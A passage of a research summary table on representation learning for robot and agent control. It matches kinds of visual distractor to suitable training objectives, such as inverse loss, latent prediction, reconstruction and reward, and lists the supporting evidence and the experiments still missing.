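| Large moving distractor | objectives without a decoder | window sizes in Bharadhwaj and colleagues; autoencoder against inverse model in Ortiz and colleagues | an inverse loss alone as the distractor grows |
| Very small controlled object | latent prediction with an inverse loss, over latent prediction alone | SLIM | inverse loss against a decoder on the same small object |
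| Distractor redrawn in every frame | inverse loss or latent prediction | moving-dot experiments | the same test on a real robot |
| Distractor moving smoothly | inverse loss, with a separate part of the latent for the rest | sliding rectangles in *CF-JEPA* | reconstruction with the same rectangles |
| Background still within an episode, different between episodes | inverse loss; latent prediction alone is the worst choice | moving-dot experiments; DROID videos | reconstruction on DROID |
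| Distractor that influenced the recorded actions | random actions, or a correction for the policy that collected the data | derivations only | any experiment that varies the strength of the link |
| Irrelevant object that the agent moves | reward | Pendharkar's controllable patch | the same test with camera images |
| Relevant object that the agent cannot move | reward, or reconstruction if the object is large enough | Pendharkar's exogenous patch; the falling fruit | a small signal, such as a traffic light, in real video |
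| New examples of a familiar distractor | inverse loss over reconstruction, but no gain over cloning when expert data are plentiful | Ortiz and colleagues | latent prediction with a reliable guard against collapse |
| New kinds of distractor | no objective by itself; adapt the encoder or edit the image | Zhu and colleagues on RePo; Chen and colleagues | all the objectives trained on the same clean scenes, then tested on the same new ones |
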